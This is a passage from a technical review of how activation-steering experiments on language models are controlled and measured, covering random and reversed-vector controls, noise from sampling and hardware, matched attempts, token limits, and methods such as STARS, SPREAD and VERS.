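All four rows would have counted as successes if the evaluation had included only mistaken users. In three of them, the vector seems to make the model oppose the user, so "contradicts the user" would be a better name than "truthful". One possible cause is that, in the new examples, the answer showing the desired behaviour always began with "No" and the opposite answer with "Yes". Even in the row that passed, Qwen's accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, so the higher score did not mean more correct answers.

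Three people also rated 1,368 written answers and almost always agreed. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's answers that stated the correct fact by 17.2 percentage points, a net gain of 11 facts out of 64. When the user was right, the share rose by 3.1 points. DeepSeek therefore passed both parts of the test with human ratings, although it had failed with both automatic measures. Qwen gained only 1.6 points when the user was wrong and did not pass. Nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so the results could differ for longer answers.

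The team had planned to use Gemma-3-27B to judge a much larger set of answers, including those from the control vectors. Its agreement with the human ratings, measured by the F1 score averaged over categories, was 0.56, well below the minimum of 0.80 the team had set in advance. The comparison with controls in free text is therefore only descriptive. So far, the human ratings provide some evidence that the DeepSeek vector corrects facts, but there is no good evidence that it does so better than a control vector.

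### The same controls across more behaviours

The *SteerCheck* audit is detailed but limited in scope. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models. It used 20 controls of each kind for each of 109 settings fixed in advance. CAA moved the probability of the matching answer by 0.124 in the intended direction, while the average shift for each of the three kinds of control was close to zero.

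Those averages make the controls look weaker than they are. A sign-randomised vector is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, so the average is near zero even if single draws have large effects. Raj's settings also include steering in both directions, so a shift that every push causes would tend to cancel out. The share of settings in which CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls is more informative:

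| Control | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 95.7% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Random, equal KL divergence | 91.3% | 84.4% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Sign-randomised, equal length | 95.7% | 53.1% | 70.0% | 79.2% | 72.5% |

A vector no different from its controls would exceed that percentile about 5% to 10% of the time, so most of these effects depend on direction. Matching on KL divergence instead of length lowers the pass rate for random vectors by 12 points, which suggests that length matching had made some of them too weak. On Llama 3.1, CAA clearly beat the sign-randomised vectors in only about half the settings. Raj treats these shares as descriptive because 20 draws are too few for a firm test of any one setting.

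### A random direction that was not neutral

A single random direction can be misleading, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, found with written stories. They trained a probe on OLMo-3.1-32B's activations to predict whether the next event would be social, meaning a change in the characters' relationships or social structure. They then steered along the probe's direction while the model wrote, with 100 stories per condition. The control was one random vector perpendicular to the probe's direction. At the two highest of six strengths, the share of social events changed by these percentage points:

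| Strength | Steering towards social events | Steering away | Random vector | Towards, relative to random | Away, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

The vector seems better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with no steering, but the opposite is true when it is compared with the random vector. One random vector isn't enough to tell which description is right, because another might have given −2 or +3. Jung and colleagues themselves call the single direction a limited control. Steering still added and removed social events relative to either baseline, so the evidence that the probe's direction matters is fairly good.

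The vector changes the general mix of events in a story, though, so "social events" is too narrow a name for it. At strength 16, steering towards social events also lowered the share of events with changes inside a character by 7.0 points and the share with changes in the physical world by 9.8 points. The rise in social events did not force these drops, because an event could have several labels.

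### Vectors for other concepts

Random and reshuffled controls can miss a vector that affects a whole category of behaviour. An example is the Qwen vector that Shih and colleagues found to work no better than one built for another task. These are the effects of their equal-length vectors, with the effect of a strong reference intervention set to 1:

| Model and task | Intended vector | Random vector | Other constructed vectors |
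|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English to Spanish | 0.82 | At most 0.09 | At most 0.09 |
| Qwen, present to past tense | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

The Qwen vector had three times the effect of the random control, so it would have passed if that had been the only control. But the other constructed vectors all had larger effects than the Qwen vector. The label "past tense" describes how the researchers built the Qwen vector, but it doesn't explain why the vector works.

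Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turned this idea into a formal test. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each was the difference between activations under an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for both frameworks. For a target t and its competitor t′, the specificity is

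specificity(t) = score for t with vector t − score for t with vector t′

An effect that both vectors share, such as making the model reason more about ethics in general, cancels out. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a useful vector should reach an average specificity of 1/12.

Prompts separated the frameworks easily in all three models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B), with a gap of 0.75 to 1 between the changes in the two scores. In the main experiment, no vector produced a gap of 1/12 or more at any strength. At the lower of two strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the paired answers were identical word for word, so the result does not depend only on the judge.

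The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a specific part d:

v_Kant = s + d and v_util = s − d

Here d made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the vector for a request to apply an unnamed framework. "Apply an ethical framework" would therefore be a more accurate name for both.

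A steering vector can pass this test. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone, built in the same way, reached 1/12 in every model at twice their natural length. The main ethics experiment had only eight test situations, but two further sets brought the total to 32 and confirmed the result at the setting they repeated. The two judge models agreed only weakly on the Kantian score.

The competing behaviour can also be one that the model already performs well. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) built a vector to help Llama-3.2-1B detect contradictions, which it never did without steering. The vector raised accuracy on those questions to 100%. When they added it on questions where the right answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector had made the model answer "contradiction" more often,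 whatever the question. A shuffle control supported this explanation, because the shuffled vectors still lay along the direction that favours one answer label over the other.

### Reversing the vector

The reverse has the same length and comes from the same examples, so it shows whether the sign matters. If e₊ and e₋ are the effects of adding and subtracting the vector, then

signed part = (e₊ − e₋)/2 and common part = (e₊ + e₋)/2

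A common part close to zero means that opposite pushes have opposite effects. These results come from *SteerCheck*'s main test and from Raj's written answers, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Adding | Subtracting | Signed part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-sycophancy (*SteerCheck*, log odds) | +4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy (Raj) | +0.48 | −0.94 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
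| Refusal (Raj) | −0.11 | −0.37 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination (Raj) | +0.22 | +0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Almost all of the *SteerCheck* vector's effect depends on its sign, so the 26.5% figure for random directions is not the share of that effect that is generic. In Raj's tests, by contrast, steering raised hallucination by the same amount in both directions, as a general disturbance would. Raj's vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions, so the name "hallucination" fits their effect on that test but not on the written answers. Raj chose the strength separately for each direction, so the comparison is not an exact reversal. Raj also did not check the judge against human ratings.

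A vector can have a clear signed effect that is the opposite of what its name suggests. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found that, in several combinations of model and concept, directions that detect the concept well suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted. A vector named for what it detects therefore needs a steering test in both directions before the name can be used to describe its effect.

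### One vector, four tasks

All of these controls take the steering strength as given. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that changing the strength can change which behaviour the vector produces. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, with negative sentiment as one of the tasks. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

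The results are counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. On that view, a longer vector means more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. One objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave strangely, and that averages of activations, such as CAA's, are more natural. Hewitt replies that such averages are odd too, that trained vectors usually steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely.

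The reply is fair, but the experiment shows only that such vectors exist, not how often CAA produces one. In practice, a vector's name should come with the strength at which the vector was tested. Checking for unrelated behaviours at a few other strengths would show whether the name applies more widely.

Many different vectors can also produce the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically different vectors with indistinguishable effects for five traits in two models. A vector can reliably make a model more formal, for example, without being the direction the model uses to represent formality.

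## Separating steering from sampling randomness

A steered model can outscore every prompt and random-direction control in one run and fall behind some of them in the next. Scores can vary for three reasons even when the model stays the same. Sampling draws different tokens each time. A benchmark includes only a few of the possible questions, and a steering vector may help more on those than on others. Small numerical differences between servers can change an answer, even under greedy decoding.

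### How far scores move by themselves

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks, 20 times each. They changed only the seed, the number that starts the random token choices. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on AIME 2024, which has only 30 competition problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

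These figures are reported as standard deviations, but the highest are probably ranges between the best and worst runs. Random token choice on 30 independent questions gives a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and it reaches that maximum only if the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly.

Variation this large can hide or imitate a real improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several further-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that the improvements on AIME 2024 were within the variation in the original model's scores. They recommend averaging at least 10 runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs on the 2025 edition of AIME and warns that even two sets of five runs can differ.

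### What greedy decoding leaves behind

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many requests the server processes together). Accuracy and answer length varied between combinations.

The cause is rounding. Models usually run in 16-bit formats, and in one of them, BF16, the numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Different hardware and batch sizes add numbers in different orders, so the scores for the next token differ slightly. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can swap them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. A long chain of reasoning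 has many such near-ties. Using the 32-bit format FP32 greatly reduces the problem, but it takes more memory and runs more slowly.

Changing hardware can shift scores substantially on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of that difference is probably sampling noise, since even an average over ten seeds can be off by a couple of points.

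Steering studies are especially prone to this problem because steering requires software that can edit activations, while the unsteered scores often come from a faster commercial service or another paper. The steered and unsteered runs then differ in software and hardware as well as in the steering vector.

### Running the steering code at zero strength

One control is to run the steering program with α = 0. The equation h′ = h + α·v then leaves every activation unchanged, so any difference from the original scores must come from the software, the hardware, the scoring or chance.

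*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used this check on Llama-3.3-70B. The study sent 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as a message in the wrong tone for the occasion, to the model on a commercial service. The model asked for clarification or otherwise put off answering 42 of them. The steering vector, computed from 50 of the requests, was the difference in mean activations between those the model put off answering and the rest. The study tested the vector on the other 50 requests with greedy decoding, running the reference weights rather than the commercial service.

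| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put off answering | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

At zero strength the rate was 40%, close to the original 42%, and a panel of model judges gave 48 of the 50 answers the same label as before. When the judges relabelled a sample of answers with the same instructions, they repeated their own label 96.3% of the time, so their inconsistency alone would produce about two mismatches in 50. The change of software therefore explains little or none of the effect.

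The zero-strength run is also the right baseline for the statistical test, because it differs from the steered runs only in the vector. At −12, the model answered all 20 requests it had put off at zero strength, and no request changed the other way. If each change were a coin toss, the probability of 20 changes in one direction would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. This is McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose label changed. At +3, the rate rises by a net five requests. Even if no request moved the other way, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06, so this step alone is weak evidence.

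A zero-strength run can't reveal every mistake. For example, it won't show that the program adds the vector at the wrong layer, because adding zero has no effect at any layer.

When the model samples its answers, the experimenter can run zero-strength steering with new seeds and compare it with the ordinary unsteered run as if it were a steering method. The true effect is zero, so the measured "gain" shows how large a difference chance produces. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, comparing two samples from the same model.

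### The variance of a measured gain

Let p be the probability that the unsteered model answers a particular question correctly, and q the same probability with steering. The true effect on that question is d = q − p. If each condition answers n questions K times each, the variance of the measured gain is

variance = [Var(d) + mean of (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / K] / n

The formula accounts for error from sampling answers and from sampling questions. A single sampled answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging K answers divides this by K, and subtracting one condition from the other adds the two variances, since the draws are independent. Var(d) is the variance of the true effect between questions, which makes the average depend on which questions were chosen. Averaging over n questions divides both terms by n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller,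 2024) separates question variance from sampling variance in this way for language model evaluations.

Suppose a study uses 30 questions and the mean of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) is 0.2. With one answer per question, sampling alone gives a standard error of

√(0.2 / 30) = 0.082, or 8.2 points

With 16 answers per question it is √(0.2 / (16 × 30)), or 2.0 points. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 15 points between questions, the standard errors are:

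| Answers per question | 30 questions, sampling part only | 30 questions, both parts | 500 questions, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The second column applies to claims about these 30 questions, and the third to claims about questions like them. Sampling more answers per question shrinks the standard error in the second column toward zero, but the one in the third never falls below 2.7 points. If more questions are available, adding them is usually a better use of computation than sampling more answers. With about the same computation, 500 questions answered once give a standard error of 2.1 points, while 30 questions answered 16 times give 3.4.

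In practice p and q are unknown, so the experimenter averages the K scores for each question in each condition, subtracts one condition's average from the other's, and divides the standard deviation of the n differences by √n. The resulting standard error includes both sources of error. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, scoring the probability of the correct option removes the error from sampling answers.

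Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling randomness, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" Suppose a model's probabilities of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Its expected score with sampling is 2/3. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into certain success and the rest into certain failure, so the score becomes 3/4. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16, and repeating the questions does not reduce it. Greedy decoding is the right choice if people will run the steered model that way, but it is a poor substitute for repeated runs.

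### Resampling whole questions

A common mistake is to treat repeated answers as extra questions. In the example above, 30 questions with 16 answers each give 480 pairs of steered and unsteered answers. Treating all 480 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 3.4, because it ignores that the 16 pairs from each question share the same true effect.

Resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, avoids this. It has three steps:

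1. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep all its steered and unsteered answers together, and compute the average gain.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains form the confidence interval.

Related questions also need to be grouped when estimating uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples each question together with all its paraphrases, because the paraphrases aren't independent. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he grouped questions by passage and 0.44 when he did not. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs paired comparisons that account for repeated answers to the same question.

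Whether a study can show that steering did no harm depends on the same standard errors. Suppose the non-inferiority margin is a loss of 2 points on a 500-question test, and the steered model scores 0.5 points lower. With four answers per question, the one-sided 95% limit on the loss is 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.2, or about 2.5 points, so the vector fails. With 16 answers, the standard error is 0.84 and the limit is 1.9, so it passes. The vector failed with four answers because the test was too noisy to rule out a 2-point loss, which doesn't show that the vector does damage. A 30-question test could rarely rule out such a loss, because the limit lies 4.5 points above the measured loss even with unlimited answers per question.

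### Equal attempts for the unsteered model

Many reasoning methods generate several answers to each question. Studies then report one of several scores:

- average accuracy over all answers;
- pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of N answers is right;
- best-of-N, the accuracy after a scoring model or a test program picks one of the N;
- majority vote, also called self-consistency, the accuracy of the most frequent answer.

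Extra attempts alone can produce large gains. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.2 will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. The control for a steered model with eight attempts should therefore be an unsteered model with eight attempts, the same temperature and the same rule for picking an answer.

The choice of score can also change whether steering appears to help. Suppose an unsteered model solves each of two problems half the time, and steering changes the probabilities to 1.0 and 0.2. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@8 falls from 99.6% to 92%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on self-distillation (a training method), looks for both scores for this reason, and also for comparisons at equal compute.

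Voting gains depend heavily on the questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from two small models, without steering, on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. A steering method that votes over 64 answers would have to beat the voting scores, not the single-answer ones. But on the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside for confirmation, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting. Estimating the voting gain from other questions is therefore a poor substitute for running the control on the questions being tested.

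Voting produced a small average gain even though it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. A few questions gained enough, up to 66 or 70 points, to outweigh many small losses.

Voting is a strong control in mathematics, where answers are short and easy to match. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes voting as the extreme case of a more general operation, which adds up the probability of each answer over every chain of reasoning that leads to it, raises the totals to a power, and rescales them to sum to one. Totals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 when squared, and a very high power leaves only the most probable answer.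 The paper's approximation of this operation came close to voting in mathematics and did best on programming tasks, where two correct programs seldom match word for word, so votes split between them. For code, a better control is to generate N programs without steering and pick one with the same tests that the steered method uses.

### Temperature as a rival explanation

A vector can also raise scores by making the model more or less certain of its next token, much as a change in temperature would. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points. If a steered model outscores the unsteered model at temperature 0.8, the unsteered model might do as well at 0.5.

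The control is a temperature sweep for both conditions on the selection questions, followed by a test of each condition at its best temperature. Miller's advice concerns lowering the temperature solely to make scores less noisy, so it doesn't conflict with this sweep.

### Two methods that steer for diversity

The controls for attempts and temperature matter most when the purpose of steering is to make several answers differ. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, introduced a method called STARS. It generates N answers in parallel and, at every token, pushes their activations apart. With the N activations as the columns of a matrix H and the N steering vectors as the columns of V, it looks for the V that maximises

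det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)]

This is the squared volume of the shape that the steered activations span, and it is small when they point in similar directions. The vectors must all have the same length and be perpendicular to one another. The set of matrices that satisfy this condition is a Stiefel manifold, which gives the method its name. Solving the problem fully at every token would be too slow, so STARS takes a single approximate step.

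One test was to write 20 test cases for each of a set of programs. The score is the share of a program's lines that at least one test case runs. Zhu and colleagues compared STARS with ordinary sampling, with random vectors, and with vectors that push each activation away from the average of the group. At the stronger of two settings, coverage in per cent was:

| Model | Temperature | Sampling | Random vectors | Away from average | STARS |
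|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 4.7 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 91.1 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 1.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 34.8 |

For Qwen at the low temperature, random vectors produce 62% of the gain. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without steering produces slightly more, 64%. The fair comparison for STARS is therefore 91% against about 74%, which is still clearly better. On Gemma, random vectors have almost no effect, and ordinary sampling stays at or below 12.5% at temperatures up to 2.0. The Qwen sweep stopped at 1.0, where coverage was still rising steeply, so a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap further.

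Coverage can rise because the tests are more varied or because more of them run. At a temperature of 0.2, only 3% of Qwen's unsteered tests ran, against 42% with STARS. But 63% ran with the vectors that push away from the average, and those tests covered fewer lines than the STARS tests. STARS therefore seems to spread its working tests over more of the code, as its designers intended.

The other test asked for four scientific ideas about each of 118 keywords, with a language model as judge. For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhu and colleagues repeated this one with three seeds. The average scores out of 10 were:

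| Temperature | Sampling | STARS, weaker | STARS, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.16 | 5.49 | 5.63 |
| 0.6 | 5.59 | 5.69 | 5.67 |
| 1.0 | 5.81 | 5.86 | 5.83 |

At a temperature of 0.2, STARS gains almost half a point, several times the variation between seeds. At 1.0, it gains at most 0.05, about the same as that variation. Raising the temperature therefore gives nearly all of the benefit without steering. Steering made the ideas more different from one another (5.75 against 5.27 at a temperature of 1.0), but their originality fell from 6.01 to 5.75.

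The unsteered baseline is also less stable than it should be. One of the paper's tables gives Gemma's unsteered coverage at a temperature of 1.0 as 5.4% and another gives it as zero, although the model and benchmark are the same and the seed was fixed. This difference hardly matters next to a gain of 30 points, but it would matter a lot for a gain of three.

### A smaller gain on mathematics

*Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents SPREAD, an earlier method from an overlapping team with the same aim. SPREAD updates its steering vectors less often, recomputing them only at tokens 100, 600, 1,100 and 1,600 and keeping them fixed in between. It maximises the volume spanned by every subset of the answers as well as by the whole group, and lets the vectors point in any direction as long as each has a set length.

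They tested two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them specialised in mathematics, at five temperatures. The score was pass@N. Taking the best temperature for each method, and the weaker of SPREAD's two strengths, gives:

| Benchmark | Questions | General model, sampling | General model, SPREAD | Mathematics model, sampling | Mathematics model, SPREAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
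| MATH500 | 500 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.0 | 52.3 |

SPREAD is ahead in every row, but on AIME 2024 it leads by a single question for each model. At matched temperatures, SPREAD wins 21 of 30 comparisons, ties two and loses seven. Its average lead is 4.3 points on AIME 2024, 0.6 on MATH500 and 0.4 on OlympiadBench. The lead is largest on AIME 2024, which is the smallest benchmark and so the most affected by chance, and is also where the team screened all 28 layers.

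The variance formula applies here too, with p and q as the probabilities of solving a question at least once in N attempts. Each setting was run once, with one seed, so K = 1. If the mean of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) is 0.1, the standard error on 30 questions is 5.8 points. The largest difference at any temperature was 10 points, or three questions, so it could easily be luck.

The AIME 2024 results have another possible problem. A judge model counted the distinct solutions to each problem. Without steering, the count was 5.5 to 6.7 in four of the ten combinations of model and temperature, but only 3.0 to 3.7 in the other six. Temperature doesn't explain the difference, because the general model had 6.2 distinct solutions at 0.4 and 3.4 at 0.6. One possible cause is that the unsteered model had about half as many attempts in those six runs. SPREAD's lead averaged 6.1 points in those six and 1.7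 in the other four. Publishing the number of answers generated in every run would show whether the attempts were unequal.

### When a token limit rewards short answers

Evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. If it is still reasoning at that point, it has given no final answer, and the question usually counts as wrong. A vector that shortens the reasoning lets more answers finish, so it can raise the score without making the reasoning any better. Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

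| Token limit | Finished, unsteered | Finished, steered | Correct, unsteered | Correct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 66 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 100 | 72 | 69 |

At the lower limit, steering appears to add six points. With enough tokens to finish, the steered model scores three points lower than the unsteered one, because some of the reasoning it skipped was useful. The first row therefore shows that steering helps under a limit of 2,048 tokens, not that it improves reasoning in general. Counting only the finished answers would still not give a fair comparison, because answers to easy problems tend to finish first. The unsteered model would score 60 out of 80 and the steered one 66 out of 95, on different sets of problems.

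Token limits differ a lot between studies. Among the published evaluations that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, most allow 32,768 tokens but some allow only about 3,000, and SPREAD's experiments allowed 2,048. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to having their answers cut off. Jalal-Kamali found that some answers from commercial models had stopped midway because several providers count hidden reasoning towards the limit. Jalal-Kamali then raised the limit, checked the providers' stated reasons for stopping, and repeated the judging and analysis. Bahuguna could not evaluate three reasoning models on hosted services with a small token budget.

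A tight token limit can also distort a voting control. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Voting over five answers raised GPT-5.2's score from 78% to 90% and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. Both starting scores are low for such easy problems, on which DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 98%. When the scoring program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the response, so it could have scored unfinished reasoning on an intermediate result. If so, voting may have helped partly by outvoting unfinished answers. A score of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 scored problems, so some are probably missing.

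The basic check is to report the share of unfinished answers in each condition and raise the length limit until that share is close to zero in both. If that takes too much compute, plotting accuracy against several limits shows whether the gain shrinks as the limit rises. A prompt that asks for brief reasoning is another useful control, since it may let as many answers finish as the steering vector does.

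Comparing the models at equal token budgets tests efficiency, which is separate from reasoning quality. If steering cuts the average answer from 1,000 tokens to 500, the steered model can make ten attempts with the tokens the unsteered model uses for five, so comparing ten steered votes with five unsteered ones is fair for a claim about efficiency. If steering makes answers longer, the unsteered model should get the extra attempts. For a claim about better reasoning, both models need the same number of attempts and enough tokens to finish each one.

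## Results on reasoning tasks

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens. Researchers steer them with three aims, and each aim has its own test and its own likely rival explanation:

| Aim | What would show success | Likely rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | More right answers than the unsteered model gets with equal attempts and enough tokens | A few words in the prompt, or another setting, would do as much |
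| Shorter reasoning | Fewer tokens, with any accuracy loss inside a margin fixed in advance | A request for brevity saves as many tokens |
| Changed habits, such as backtracking | A larger change than random vectors of the same size cause | The vector changes the words that a detector counts, and the habit continues |

Shortening a model's reasoning can conflict with keeping its answers correct. A vector that suppresses backtracking will probably shorten the text, but it may also stop the model from catching a mistake.

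### How VERS turns edited text into a vector

Shorter reasoning has the best-controlled evidence. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steers Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, to doubt itself less often. The method relies on a natural language autoencoder, a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Vitenko trained such a pair on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers, then built the vector in five steps:

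1. Take one correct solution to a competition problem and find the 35 paragraph breaks after which the model starts to doubt itself, with a word such as "Wait" or "But".
2. At each break, have the verbalizer describe the activation. The last paragraph of the description predicts what text comes next.
3. Replace that prediction with a fixed one, in which the solution simply continues.
4. Have the reconstructor turn both descriptions into activations. Subtract the original from the edited one and scale the difference to length 1.
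5. Average the 35 differences and scale the result to length 1. Call it N.

While the model reasons, the program changes the activation at every paragraph break after token 256:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

The vector seems to depend more on the inserted sentence than on the solution. Vectors from other solutions and other breaks had cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another, while five paraphrases of the inserted prediction gave vectors with an average cosine of only 0.754. The autoencoder explains only 30% of the variance in activations on reasoning text, compared with 63% on web and chat text. The reconstructor alone, given two hand-written sentences, might produce an equally good vector, but Vitenko did not test this.

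Vitenko did test whether a single edit does what its text describes. At one paragraph break, the program added either the "continue" edit, an edit that predicts doubt, or a random vector of the same length. The table gives the share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt:

| Place of the edit (α = 0.25) | Nothing added | Continue edit | Doubt edit | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
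| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 6.5% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 74.2% | 96.7% | 94.1% |

At this strength, the effect depends on the meaning of the edit. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt. The full method runs at four times this strength, so it needs its own random controls.

### A close contest with a short instruction

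To choose the settings, Vitenko tried 16 combinations of strength and starting point on 200 development questions, then ran the best four on 400 and picked the one that used the fewest tokens while losing no more than 2 points of accuracy. Vitenko ran the same search for a rival vector, an ordinary mean difference between activations before normal paragraphs and before "Wait", computed from 297 solutions. The prompt control had only two wordings, and the better one was "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations."

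With everything frozen, the model answered each test question four times at temperature 0.6. The non-inferiority margin was a loss of 2 points. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Questions | Unsteered accuracy | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy change | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
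| All 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 (−1.42 to −0.21) | 34.9% | −0.09 (−0.83 to +0.63) |
| 997 easy | 99.1% | 42.6% | −1.03 (−1.50 to −0.58) | 36.6% | −0.98 (−1.55 to −0.45) |
| 322 others | 63.3% | 51.0% | −0.16 (−2.25 to +1.86) | 32.1% | +2.64 (+0.08 to +5.36) |

Both methods pass on the full set. VERS uses about 17% fewer tokens than the prompt and scores 0.7 points lower. Someone paying per token might accept that trade, but the improvement is much smaller than "46% fewer tokens" suggests.

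On the 322 harder questions, the prompt makes the model both more accurate and briefer, and VERS scores 2.8 points below the prompt (interval 0.2 to 5.4). These questions include every one that the model had failed at least once in an earlier screening. Eighty-six of them were also development questions, so this part of the test is not fully held out. The overlap should favour VERS, which had more settings to choose from, so it can't explain the prompt's lead. None of the 997 easy questions were used in development. The model had solved each of them in all four earlier attempts, which leaves almost no room to improve, and both methods lose about a point.

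On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, no method that saved tokens stayed inside the margin:

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| VERS | 31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) |
| Mean-difference vector | 20.1% | −1.45 (−2.60 to −0.35) |
| Concision prompt | 23.9% | −1.75 (−3.05 to −0.45) |
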